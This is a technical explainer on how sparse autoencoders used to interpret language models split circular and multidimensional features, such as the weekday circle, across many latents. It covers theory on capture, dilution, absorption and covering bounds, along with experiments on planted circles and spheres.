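# How Sparse Autoencoders Split Circular and Multidimensional Features Across Many Latents

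## Sparse autoencoders and features with more than one dimension

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers use to break down the internal states of another neural network, usually a large language model. It describes each state as a sum of a few parts from a long learned list, in the hope that each part will match something a person can name. The method fits best when each thing the model represents has its own single direction in the model's internal space. Some things do not, and the standard example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, represents the seven days in order around a circle, which lies in a plane inside a much larger space.

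An SAE usually splits this circle across several units. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained several kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, and found units that respond selectively to particular days. Inspecting a Monday unit and a Thursday unit separately does not reveal that the two days lie three steps apart on the same circle. It is an open question whether this splitting is a fault in the method or, for some features, a reasonable description of them.

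### What a sparse autoencoder computes

At each layer, a language model turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Llama 3.1 8B this list has 4,096 entries. Interpreting the entries one by one, as the outputs of single neurons, is difficult because neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. The features interfere a little with one another, but the interference is tolerable because only a few features are active on any one input.

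An SAE tries to recover those directions. For an activation vector $x$, its encoder computes a list of activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{pre} + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Here $W_{enc}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{pre}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit of the SAE is called a latent, and has an activation $z_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$, which is a vector of length one. Because of the ReLU, a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it.

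The list of latents is much longer than the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went up to 16 million latents for GPT-4. With so many directions available there are endless ways to add up to the same vector, so the training cost has to include some preference among them. In the original design the cost is

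$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The decoder directions need a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could shrink all its activations and lengthen its directions to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without making the SAE any sparser. Researchers want a low L0, the number of latents active on an input, but gradient descent cannot minimise a count directly, so they use the L1 penalty instead.

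Later designs mostly change how the SAE enforces sparsity. The standard L1 design uses the cost above, which also pulls every activation towards zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty and the researcher sets L0 directly. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a whole batch of inputs, which lets a complicated input use more than $k$ latents and a simple one fewer. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested portions of its dictionary to rebuild the input on their own, which encourages the smallest portion to hold the most general features. The term "flat SAE" covers all five designs, in which latents switch on individually, with no built-in grouping.

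These training rules don't require latents to be meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, but it would reveal no structure. An SAE can therefore have low error and high sparsity and still describe a circle very poorly.

### Features that occupy a plane or more

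The usual justification for SAEs treats a feature as a line. A feature has a direction, and its only variable is how strongly it is present. Engels and colleagues proposed a broader model, which most later work on the subject assumes in some form:

$$x = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

For each feature, $f_i$ is a short list of coordinates and $V_i$ is a matrix that places those coordinates in the model's activation space. For the weekdays, $f_i$ could be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, where the angle $\theta$ advances by a seventh of a turn each day, and $V_i$ would determine the plane in which the circle lies. On a token unrelated to weekdays, $f_i$ is zero. If every $f_i$ has a single coordinate, the formula reduces to the older picture of features as lines.

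In this model, few features are active on any input, and their subspaces are nearly orthogonal. This means that, for a small number $\delta$, no unit vector in one subspace has a dot product larger than $\delta$ with a unit vector in another. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 2,048 planes at exact right angles, so storing more requires letting them overlap slightly. Engels and colleagues also require each feature to be irreducible, which means roughly that no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts or parts that never occur together.

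Bhalla and colleagues use a closely related model in which each active feature contributes a point on a smooth curve or surface, called its feature manifold. They adopt this model because it allows precise statements, without claiming that real networks follow it. They then check how far those statements hold in a real language model.

The dimension of a manifold can be lower than the dimension of the subspace that contains it. A circle has dimension 1, since a single angle fixes a point on it, but it needs a plane. A helix also has dimension 1 but needs three dimensions. The surface of a sphere has dimension 2 and needs three, while a torus, in the form that Bhalla and colleagues use, has dimension 2 and needs four. The dimension of the subspace sets how many decoder directions an SAE needs to span the feature. The dimension of the manifold affects how many latents it needs to cover the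 feature piece by piece, because a surface needs more patches than a curve at the same fineness.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Fragmentation, the outcome described at the start of this section, occurs when more latents represent a feature than its subspace has dimensions, and no single latent represents the whole feature. The weekday plane has two dimensions. If nine latents reconstruct it, researchers can see the circle only by knowing which nine to examine together.

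Capture is the opposite of fragmentation. Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold whose subspace has $k$ dimensions if the summed contributions of one fixed set of at most $k$ latents match every point of the manifold to within a chosen error. For the weekdays, the same two latents would fire on all seven days in changing proportions, and plotting one activation against the other would redraw the circle. Because latent activations cannot be negative, the circle would also have to lie entirely inside the wedge between the two decoder directions. This restriction is one reason to doubt that SAEs achieve capture easily.

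An SAE tiles the manifold when different latents respond to different regions of it. Place cells in the hippocampus tile an animal's surroundings in a similar way. Each cell fires when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, so together the cells indicate the animal's position. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling.

When a circle is shattered, the active regions of its latents barely overlap, so the latents almost never fire together. For example, seven latents might each fire on one weekday, and moving from Monday to Tuesday would switch one latent off and the next one on.

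In dilution, the regions overlap heavily and several latents play nearly the same role. Suppose twenty latents cover the days of the week. Five fire on Tuesday, and three of those fire again on Wednesday along with two others. The active set changes gradually around the circle, and no pair of latents accounts for the whole circle. According to Bhalla and colleagues, a diluted manifold often has about ten times as many latents as its subspace has dimensions.

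All three arrangements can reconstruct the activation vectors accurately, so reconstruction error cannot be used to distinguish them. Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the problematic one for interpretation, and they place the SAEs they trained on Llama in that regime. They reason that capture and shattering both produce clear firing patterns, since the latents either always fire together or almost never do. A diluted group shows a mixture of the two patterns, which makes it harder to find.

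### Subtype splitting and feature absorption

SAEs also split features that have no curved shape, and papers describe this in similar terms. Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" for what happened when they enlarged a dictionary. With 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. With 4,096 latents, three did: one preferred letters, one preferred digits, and one responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simpler case in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, where one latent fired on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on those that start with a capital "L".

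Chanin and colleagues do not consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself, because each new latent is still easy to identify. A latent for capital "L" fully describes a subtype, but if the model stores the week as a circle, a latent for Tuesday leaves out Tuesday's position among the other days. Counting latents does not distinguish the two cases, because a small SAE could have one weekday latent and a larger SAE seven whether the days are separate subtypes or points on a circle. Distinguishing them requires evidence about the geometry of the model's representations.

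Feature absorption is a different failure that affects features in a hierarchy. The word "short" starts with S, so whenever the feature "short" is active, "starts with S" should be active too. Suppose the two features have directions at right angles and each has size 1. Using a separate latent for each feature, with activations of 1, gives an L1 penalty of 2. But a single latent pointing along the diagonal between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect either way, and the single latent has both a lower L1 and a lower L0. The SAE therefore learns a "short" latent that includes some of the S direction, and the general "starts with S" latent does not activate on that word.

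Chanin and colleagues showed this in a toy setting with four features in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. When they made one feature fire only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the more specific feature was present, and the latent for the specific feature took on the directions of both. They then found the same thing in Gemma. One latent classified tokens that start with S fairly well (an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect) but did not fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead. This latent was only about a fifth as aligned with the S direction as the main latent, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers removed the S component from this latent,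 switching it off no longer affected the model's answer about the first letter.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language model SAE it tested, hundreds in all. Absorption doesn't require a manifold, since it also occurs in a toy setting where every feature is a single line, as SAEs assume. With weekdays, absorption would look like a general "day of the week" latent that fires on six days but not on Tuesday, because a Tuesday latent has taken over its contribution. The circle could well fragment at the same time, since both effects come from the same pressure to activate one specialised latent instead of several general ones. Engels and colleagues make this argument for circles, reasoning that the sparsity penalty discourages a solution with just two latents and favours many that span the same plane.

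### Early statements of the idea

Researchers suspected that features might have more than one dimension soon after they began using SAEs on language models. Bricken and colleagues first pictured features as separate one-dimensional objects spread roughly evenly through the space, but they found that related features clustered together. In their discussion, they suggested that features might not be one-dimensional, and that there could be higher-dimensional "feature manifolds". They noted that some manifolds would have no unique description as a finite number of one-dimensional features, and wondered whether this might explain why features kept splitting as the dictionary grew. If so, such a feature would have no correct number of latents, and adding latents would only cover it more finely. They ran no experiment to test this speculation.

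Nine months later Chris Olah, who co-wrote that work, returned to the subject in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, prompted by an early version of the work by Engels and colleagues. He wrote that the "linear representation hypothesis" had mixed up the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He thought linear behaviour was much more important. It has two parts. Composition as addition means that the model represents several features at once by adding their vectors. Intensity as scaling means that a stronger or weaker instance of a feature is a longer or shorter version of the same vector. A circle can satisfy both. Each point on it then defines a ray from zero, so a faint "Tuesday" and a strong "Tuesday" lie along one line, and the whole circle shrinks to zero as the feature fades.

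The word "fragmentation" makes SAEs sound worse than this description does. A ray has a fixed meaning, so a latent that points at Tuesday represents something real. But a circle has infinitely many rays, and there is no reason to single out seven of them unless the model itself treats those seven differently. Olah also warned that the simplest picture of a manifold may leave out something important. Neighbouring points on a manifold are nearly parallel, and a model that needs to tell them apart may bend the manifold through extra dimensions. What looks like noise around a clean circle could therefore be part of the representation.

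He then asked what distinguishes a multidimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional features that occur together, and suggested continuity as a sign. If the model's representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous object. He was not at all confident that his definitions would last. For weekdays, Engels and colleagues report that the circular representations they studied do reflect a continuous notion of time, which favours treating the week as one feature.

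## Mathematical reasons for splitting a circle into many latents

Engels and colleagues reasoned that a sparsity penalty would favour many latents in the weekday plane over two. This argument is easy to check on a perfect circle, because every quantity involved has an exact formula. The calculation shows that a penalty on activation size favours extra latents slightly, while a tight limit on the number of active latents favours them strongly.

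### A circle worked by hand

Suppose the data are uniformly distributed on the unit circle, and an SAE has $N$ atoms (decoder directions) spaced equally around it. Two atoms can only produce points in the wedge between them, so covering the whole plane takes at least three atoms.

Every point on the circle sits between two neighbouring atoms, which are an angle $\alpha = 2\pi/N$ apart. If the point is at an angle $\varphi$ from the first of them, these two activations rebuild it exactly:

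$$z_1 = \frac{\sin(\alpha-\varphi)}{\sin\alpha}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha}$$

Their sum is the L1 cost of the point. It is 1 when the point falls on an atom and largest when the point is halfway between two, where it equals $1/\cos(\alpha/2)$. With four atoms, the halfway cost is about 1.41. Averaging over the whole circle gives

$$\text{mean L1 cost} = \frac{N}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{N}$$

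The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the weights, can't fall below 1, because unit vectors with weights that add up to less than 1 cannot sum to another unit vector. Any excess over 1 arises because no atom points in exactly the right direction.

If only one latent can be active, most points can no longer be reconstructed exactly. The best option is the nearest atom, which gives an error of at most $\sin(\pi/N)$.

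| Atoms | Mean L1 cost, two active | Largest error, one active |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.654 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.383 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.131 |
| 32 | 1.003 | 0.098 |

Adding atoms lowers the L1 norm (middle column), but the gain shrinks fast. Going from 4 atoms to 8 lowers it by 0.218, going from 8 to 24 lowers it by only 0.049, and adding more could lower it by at most another 0.006. With $N$ atoms, the L1 norm exceeds 1 by roughly $3.3/N^2$, so doubling the number of atoms divides the excess by four. For a small penalty $\lambda$, the training loss falls by about $\lambda$ times the drop in L1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on this circle and found that tiling reduces the total loss slightly.

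In this part of the calculation, almost every point on the circle activates two latents, whether the SAE has three atoms or three hundred. Adding atoms therefore splits the circle into more pieces without changing L0.

The right-hand column falls much more slowly. With one active latent, keeping the error below 0.1 takes 32 atoms, and keeping it below 0.01 takes 315. Training therefore strongly favors adding more atoms when an SAE can use only one active latent for the circle.

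### How many atoms a tight budget requires

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended the one-latent calculation to features of any dimension. Their setting has a feature whose subspace has dimension $d$, with values at distance $t$ from zero, and a budget of $k$ active latents. They count the smallest number of atoms $N$ such that every value of the feature lies within $\varepsilon$ of something that $k$ of the atoms can produce. When the budget is smaller than the dimension, they prove that

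$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}, \qquad 1 \le k < d$$

The constant $C$ depends on $d$, on $k$ and on how much of the subspace the feature fills. When $k$ reaches $d$, any $d$ atoms that form a basis of the subspace reconstruct every value exactly.

The exponent in the bound matters more than the constant. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many atoms, as in the hand calculation. For a feature that fills a sphere in three dimensions, the same improvement multiplies the bound by 100 with one active latent but only by about 3 with two. For a six-dimensional feature, the factor is 100,000 with one active latent, 10 with three and less than 2 with five. Most of the increase in atoms is therefore avoided well before the number of active latents reaches the dimension of the feature.

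The proof compares areas. Any $k$ atoms span a subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. The points on the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of this subspace form a band whose area is at most a constant times $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$, because the band is thin in $d-k$ directions. There are at most $kN^k$ ways to choose up to $k$ atoms out of $N$, and so at most $kN^k$ bands. Together the bands must cover the region that the feature fills, so their total area must be at least the area of that region. Solving for $N$ gives the bound. Atoms that point partly outside the feature's subspace don't help, since replacing them with their projections into the subspace can only bring them closer to the feature.

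This count understates how many atoms an SAE needs, because it allows negative activations, which let a single atom cover both ends of a line through zero. For the full circle at an error of 0.1, the constant is close to 1, so the bound requires about 10 atoms. The true number is 16 with negative activations and 32 without. Requiring non-negative activations also raises the minimum for exact reconstruction from $d$ atoms to $d+1$, so the circle needs three atoms instead of two.

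The bound assumes a condition that Dalili and Mahdavi call local richness. The feature must take every value in some patch of the sphere in its subspace, however small, and every value in the patch's mirror image on the opposite side. Without such a condition, the argument about areas fails because a set with no area is easy to cover.

Several of the manifolds in the previous section don't meet this condition. A helix, for example, is a curve, and a curve cannot fill a patch of a sphere's surface. Atoms placed at intervals along the helix can cover it, and their number grows only as $1/\varepsilon$, while the bound for a feature that fills a three-dimensional region grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Dalili and Mahdavi write that the number of atoms can grow exponentially with the dimension of a feature. This holds for features that spread out through their subspace, but for a curve that winds through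 many dimensions, the growth depends on the dimension of the curve itself, which is 1.

The result is weaker still when extended to superposition, where other features are active at the same time. The same bound holds with $\varepsilon$ replaced by $\varepsilon + \eta + \mu s t$, where $\eta$ is the size of the noise, $s$ is the largest number of features active at once and $\mu$ is the largest overlap between two feature subspaces. With $\mu = 0.01$, $s = 20$ and $t = 1$, the last term is 0.2. The bound then stops rising once $\varepsilon$ is well below 0.2, because interference could hide any finer detail.

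In this extension, $k$ must also count the latents that are active on the input for other features. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama used target sparsities of 64, 128 and 256, far more than the two dimensions of a weekday circle, so the theorem doesn't imply that these SAEs must split the circle. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that their bound needs a budget per feature that is smaller than the feature's dimension, and no SAE in common use sets such a budget explicitly. But it could arise indirectly. If an input contains 40 active planes and the SAE allows 64 active latents, giving every plane two latents would take 80, so some planes will get at most one.

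### Seven weekdays as seven points

The weekdays are a poor fit for local richness if the model places them at exactly seven points on the circle, because seven points do not fill an arc of any length.

In that case seven atoms, one pointing at each day, rebuild the feature exactly. Each day activates one latent at a value of 1, so the error is zero and both L0 and the L1 cost are 1. None of these can go lower, so an eighth atom would not help. The feature still splits by Dalili and Mahdavi's definition, which applies whenever a budget of $k$ latents requires more than $k$ atoms, but seven atoms are enough however small the permitted error is.

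Alternatively, four atoms can describe the same seven points by their two coordinates in the plane, with one atom for each sign of each coordinate. The mean L1 norm is then 1.27, and an average of 1.86 latents are active. The seven separate latents score better under any of the usual sparsity criteria. If the model represents the days as seven separate positions, shattering is the sparsest description of them and also a reasonable one.

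Real activations vary more, because the vector for "Tuesday" changes with its context. If the values for each day filled an arc extending three degrees on either side of its centre, the bound could apply, but only to errors smaller than about 5 per cent of the circle's radius. For an SAE that tolerates larger errors, the geometry would still not require more than seven latents. The weekday data of Bhalla and colleagues come from 420 prompts that combine a day with a time, so they vary more than seven bare names would.

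### Why an L1 penalty favours extra directions

The covering bound concerns how many atoms are necessary. Dalili and Mahdavi also ask which dictionary has the lowest loss under an L1 penalty when a small one is already sufficient. They start with an ideal dictionary, a set of perpendicular atoms that exactly spans the feature's subspace, and show that adding one more atom in that subspace always lowers the loss.

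They assume that the feature's values are spread evenly over the whole sphere of radius $t$, and they allow negative activations. They also assume optimal codes, which means that each input gets whatever activations minimise its loss. With half the squared error as the reconstruction term (a choice that only rescales $\lambda$), the loss on one input $x$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\|x - \sum_i z_i v_i\Big\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

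where the $v_i$ are the atoms. Because the atoms are perpendicular, each coordinate of $x$ can be handled separately. The best activation for a coordinate is the coordinate itself, moved towards zero by $\lambda$, or zero if the coordinate is smaller than $\lambda$. This rule is known as soft thresholding. It leaves an error of exactly $\lambda$ in every coordinate that is larger than $\lambda$.

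In a plane, these two errors combine into a diagonal leftover vector of length $\lambda\sqrt{2}$. Adding an atom $w$ along that diagonal with a small activation $z$ lowers the reconstruction term by $\sqrt{2}\lambda z - z^2/2$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda z$. Since $\sqrt{2}$ is greater than 1, the total loss falls. The best choice is $z = \lambda(\sqrt{2}-1)$, which lowers the loss on that input by $\lambda^2(\sqrt{2}-1)^2/2$.

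The same steps work in any number of dimensions and for any added direction in the subspace other than the existing atoms and their opposites. If $c$ is the list of coordinates of $w$, with $\|c\|_1$ the sum of their sizes, the average loss falls by at least

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\left(\|c\|_1 - 1\right)^2 \Pr(U_c)$$

Here $U_c$ is the set of inputs whose coordinates are all larger than $\lambda$ in absolute value and match the signs of $c$ wherever $c$ is not zero. Because $w$ has length one and is neither an original atom nor the negative of one, $\|c\|_1$ is greater than 1. The result requires $\lambda$ to be smaller than $t/\sqrt{d}$, since a larger penalty would leave no inputs in $U_c$.

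For a circle with $t = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and a diagonal atom, $\|c\|_1$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and about 22 per cent of inputs fall in $U_c$. The guaranteed reduction in loss is about $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$, which is tiny compared with the average loss of about 0.118. The guarantee is very conservative because the proof leaves the activations of the original atoms unchanged and counts only one of the two quadrants that benefit. Using the best activations for all three atoms reduces the loss by about 0.009, or nearly 8 per cent.

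The larger dictionary in this comparison has an extra atom, so Dalili and Mahdavi also give a result for a dictionary of fixed size. Suppose the dictionary contains the ideal atoms and some spare copies of them. Rotating one copy away from its original, towards the diagonal, lowers the loss, however small the rotation. The compact solution is therefore not a local minimum when the SAE has even one spare latent, and training can lower the loss by moving away from it.

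These results explain why an L1 SAE would tend to leave the compact solution. They don't show which solution it would reach instead, and the hand calculation suggests that the benefit of adding atoms shrinks quickly as their number grows. In a real SAE, using a latent for the circle also makes it unavailable for representing something else.

The proof also does not cover TopK, as Dalili and Mahdavi point out. A TopK SAE does not penalize large activations, so there is no shrinkage and no leftover vector for an extra atom to reconstruct. If two latents can be active at once for the circle, three atoms already give zero error, so a fourth cannot reduce it. Splitting the circle helps a TopK SAE only when its budget is too small to give the circle two active latents, which is the case the covering bound describes.

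A direct L0 penalty can favor shattering because adding atoms reduces the error of using only the nearest one. With four atoms on the circle, this one-latent code has a mean squared error of about 0.18. With 24 atoms, the error is about 0.0057. The exact code needs two active latents, so the one-latent code has the lower loss whenever the penalty per active latent is larger than its error.

### When a dictionary does capture the circle

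Bhalla and colleagues prove a result that points the other way. Under certain conditions, a compact set of atoms does capture the manifold.

The main condition limits the dictionary's coherence, which is the largest absolute dot product between any two different atoms. Let $k$ now be the dimension of the subspace that contains the manifold. The theorem assumes that some $k$ atoms span exactly this subspace and that the coherence of the whole dictionary is below $1/(2k-1)$. If the SAE's reconstruction error on the manifold is also small, those $k$ atoms alone reconstruct the manifold with an error of similar size.

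The threshold is easy to derive for a plane. Take a point $x = z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2$ with $|z_1| \ge |z_2|$, and let $\mu$ be the coherence. The dot product of $x$ with $v_1$ has absolute value at least $|z_1|(1-\mu)$, while its dot product with any atom outside the pair has absolute value at most $2\mu|z_1|$. If $\mu < 1/3$, then $1-\mu > 2\mu$, so a procedure that always picks the best-aligned atom will start with one of the correct two. The same reasoning with $k$ atoms gives a threshold of $1/(2k-1)$, which is 1/5 for a sphere and 1/7 for a torus in four dimensions.

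Bhalla and colleagues' proof uses a procedure of this kind, called orthogonal matching pursuit. It picks the atom most aligned with the input, fits the input as well as possible with the atoms chosen so far, and repeats on whatever remains. Their bound on the error also contains a factor of $1/(1-(2k-1)\mu)$, which grows as the coherence approaches the limit. For a plane, this factor is about 1.4 at a coherence of 0.1 and 10 at 0.3.

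However, this condition excludes dictionaries that split the circle into many latents. Any three directions in a plane include two whose lines are at most 60 degrees apart, so their coherence is at least 1/2, above the limit of 1/3. With seven atoms in the plane, the coherence is at least 0.90. A dictionary that meets the condition can therefore have at most two atoms in the weekday plane. The theorem assumes that the dictionary has not split the circle, and shows that a good choice of activations will then use it compactly. It does not show whether training would produce such a dictionary.

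The condition also applies to the entire dictionary, including atoms unrelated to the circle. Pairs of unrelated features are unlikely to violate it, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have dot products of around 0.016, but related features easily could. In the earlier example of feature absorption, the diagonal latent for "short" has a dot product of 0.71 with the "starts with S" direction. The theorem does not apply if the dictionary contains even one such pair.

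Another difficulty is that SAE activations cannot be negative, while orthogonal matching pursuit allows negative coefficients. With two perpendicular atoms, a circle of radius 1 fits inside the wedge of non-negative combinations only if its centre is at least 1.41 from zero. Bhalla and colleagues absorb offsets into the SAE's bias. That works when analysing one manifold alone, but a real SAE has a single bias shared by every input, so it cannot shift each feature separately.

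The two sets of results are compatible because one concerns what a suitable dictionary can represent and the other concerns which dictionary gives a lower L1 loss. Dalili and Mahdavi describe them as complementary. Together, the results suggest that a compact description of a circle is possible in principle, but that an L1 SAE with more latents than it needs will tend to move away from it.

### An impossibility result for dictionaries of points

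Bhalla and colleagues also mention an impossibility claim for SAE designs inspired by manifold learning, a family of methods for finding curved shapes in data. The claim applies to designs whose atoms are points in the space, called landmarks. These designs rebuild an input as a weighted average of nearby landmarks, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The claim does not cover the flat SAEs discussed so far.

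Landmarks work well for a single manifold. If they are dense enough, they sample its shape faithfully, and linking neighbouring landmarks recovers features such as loops. Problems arise when two manifolds are active at once. Suppose each input is the sum of a point on one circle and a point on a second circle in a perpendicular plane. Every landmark must then lie near one of these sums, so it encodes a particular combination of the two positions.

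The appendix proves that such landmarks can't lie on either of the original circles. Any landmark near a sum of points from the two circles has a component from the second circle, which points on the first circle lack. If both circles have radius 1 and the landmarks are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, every landmark is at least $1-\varepsilon$ away from the first circle. The landmarks tile the combined surface, and no subset of them isolates one circle. This tiling also takes many more landmarks. Covering each circle at 24 positions would take 48 atoms if the circles could be handled separately, but a grid over their combinations has 576 positions.

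The formal statement assumes that the second manifold never passes through zero, so it doesn't cover features that are sometimes absent. Such a feature contributes zero on the inputs where it is absent, and a landmark could then lie on the first circle. But a weighted average of points on the two unit circles still couldn't reconstruct an input where both features are present, because the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors has length about 1.41 and the average can't be longer than 1.

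Flat SAEs avoid this obstruction because their activations don't have to add up to a fixed total. The latents for one circle can contribute in full, however active the latents for the other are. Because of the obstruction, Bhalla and colleagues set aside dictionaries of points for the rest of their study. They suggest that separate sets of weights for different features might fix the problem, but they do not pursue the idea.

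### Ideal codes and trained encoders

Both the L1 result and the recovery theorem assume activations that an SAE may not be able to compute. Dalili and Mahdavi choose the best activations for each input separately, and Bhalla and colleagues use orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects atoms over several rounds. An SAE's encoder computes its activations with only one matrix multiplication and one thresholding step. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the amortisation gap.

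An ordinary encoder generally can't produce the exact two-latent code for a circle. Any linear function on a circle is a cosine of the angle plus a constant, so a latent with a ReLU can only have an activation shaped like the top of a cosine wave. In the exact code, the activation is closer to a triangular peak. The exception is a circle with four atoms, where the two shapes are the same and an ordinary encoder can produce the exact code.

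With eight atoms, the encoder's activations don't match the exact code everywhere on the circle. If each latent has an activation of 1 at its own direction and 0 at its neighbours' directions, as the exact code requires, then halfway between two atoms the encoder gives both latents an activation of 0.74. The exact value is 0.54, so the reconstruction there is 37 per cent too long.

The encoder can avoid this error by letting each latent fire over half of the circle. Any even number of atoms, four or more, can then reconstruct every point exactly if the activations are suitably scaled. But half of the latents are active at every point, and the mean L1 norm of the activations is 1.273 however many atoms there are. This arrangement resembles dilution, and adding atoms beyond four improves neither the reconstruction nor the L1 norm.

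A trained ReLU encoder therefore has to balance reconstruction error against the L1 penalty, and it can't reach the full savings in the table above. The L1 result has the same limitation. Dalili and Mahdavi's loss with optimal codes is a lower bound on the loss of any SAE with the same decoder, so the savings they prove for ideal activations may shrink or disappear when an encoder computes the activations. The encoder may also spread the representation across other latents, even if the dictionary contains two atoms that span the weekday plane and the best activations would use only those two.

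## Experiments with planted circles, spheres and subspaces

Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained encoder represents a circle with two latents or spreads it over dozens. This is hard to measure in a language model, because nobody knows in advance which features exist or how many dimensions each one has. Several groups have therefore trained SAEs on planted data, artificial vectors built from circles, spheres or subspaces that the researchers chose. Because they know the plane of every circle and the position of every input on it, they can count how many latents a circle uses and see where each one fires.

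Experiments on planted data cannot show whether a language model's activations have the same structure. They mostly draw positions uniformly along each shape and choose the active features independently. In a language model, weekdays form seven clusters, and whenever the feature "short" is active, "starts with S" is active too. The results depend strongly on the conditions in the planted data, so they apply to a language model only to the extent that its activations meet those conditions.

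### Circles and spheres of fixed radius

In the smallest of these experiments, Engels and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) on points spread uniformly around a unit circle. With two latents, the SAE captured the circle. Both latents fired on every input, and the SAE's bias provided an offset that allowed their non-negative activations to reach the whole circle. With ten latents, the bias fell to about zero, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents fired on each input. Engels and colleagues remark that there is no natural choice of directions in the ten-latent case.

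To capture the circle exactly, two latents need activations that sum to at least 2 on average, whereas four atoms at right angles need only 1.27, so an L1 penalty favours the four atoms. L0 does not favour capture either, because both solutions have two latents active on almost every input. The SAE with two latents captured the circle because it had too few latents for the four-atom solution.

Engels and colleagues then planted two circles in perpendicular planes of a 10-dimensional space. Each input lay on one circle or the other, and the SAE had 64 latents. The SAE split each circle across several latents, but almost every latent that ever fired pointed into just one of the two planes, with hardly any mixing. Grouping the latents by the angles between them recovered both circles. This was an easy test because the two circles never appeared in the same input and their planes did not overlap.

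In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath extended the single-shape test to hollow spheres of higher dimension, to find how many latents one feature could use before the loss stopped improving. The loss levelled off after dozens of latents for a circle, but kept falling up to at least 10,000 for the higher-dimensional spheres. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, the loss on spheres of dimension 6 to 8 fell roughly as the number of latents to the power $-0.05$. At that rate, doubling the latents lowers the loss by about 3 per cent, and multiplying them by a hundred lowers it by about 20 per cent.

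The L1 penalty of the simplest exact solution explains why tiling can help more on higher-dimensional spheres. That solution, a signed basis, uses two latents for each axis of the feature's subspace, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. On a sphere of radius 1, its average L1 penalty is 1.27 in two dimensions, 2.04 in six and 2.33 in eight, while the penalty with unlimited atoms is 1 in every case. Tiling can therefore remove at most about a fifth of the penalty on a circle but more than half of it in eight dimensions. In eight dimensions, however, the penalty falls slowly as atoms are added, because it takes a huge number of them to put one close to every point.

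### Features that vary in intensity

In all of these tests, the points were the same distance from zero. Michaud and colleagues repeated theirs with distances ranging from 0.5 to 2, so that the feature could be faint or strong. This time, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, or about four for a circle and sixteen for an eight-dimensional feature. JumpReLU SAEs, trained with a different sparsity penalty, behaved the same way.

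They interpret the plateau as a signed basis, which would need exactly two latents per dimension. They regard varying intensity as the more realistic case because Engels and colleagues had seen it in language models. They call this result probably the strongest argument against the worry that manifolds use up an SAE's latents.

A likely reason is that the encoder subtracts a fixed amount from each latent's input, but the right amount depends on the points' distance from the origin. The subtraction makes a latent fire on only a narrow arc, because only points close to its direction keep the input above zero. The eight-atom encoder from the previous section, for example, is tuned for radius 1. At radius 0.5 no latent fires and the reconstruction is zero. At radius 2, a point lying exactly on an atom gets a reconstruction of length 7.8 instead of 2.

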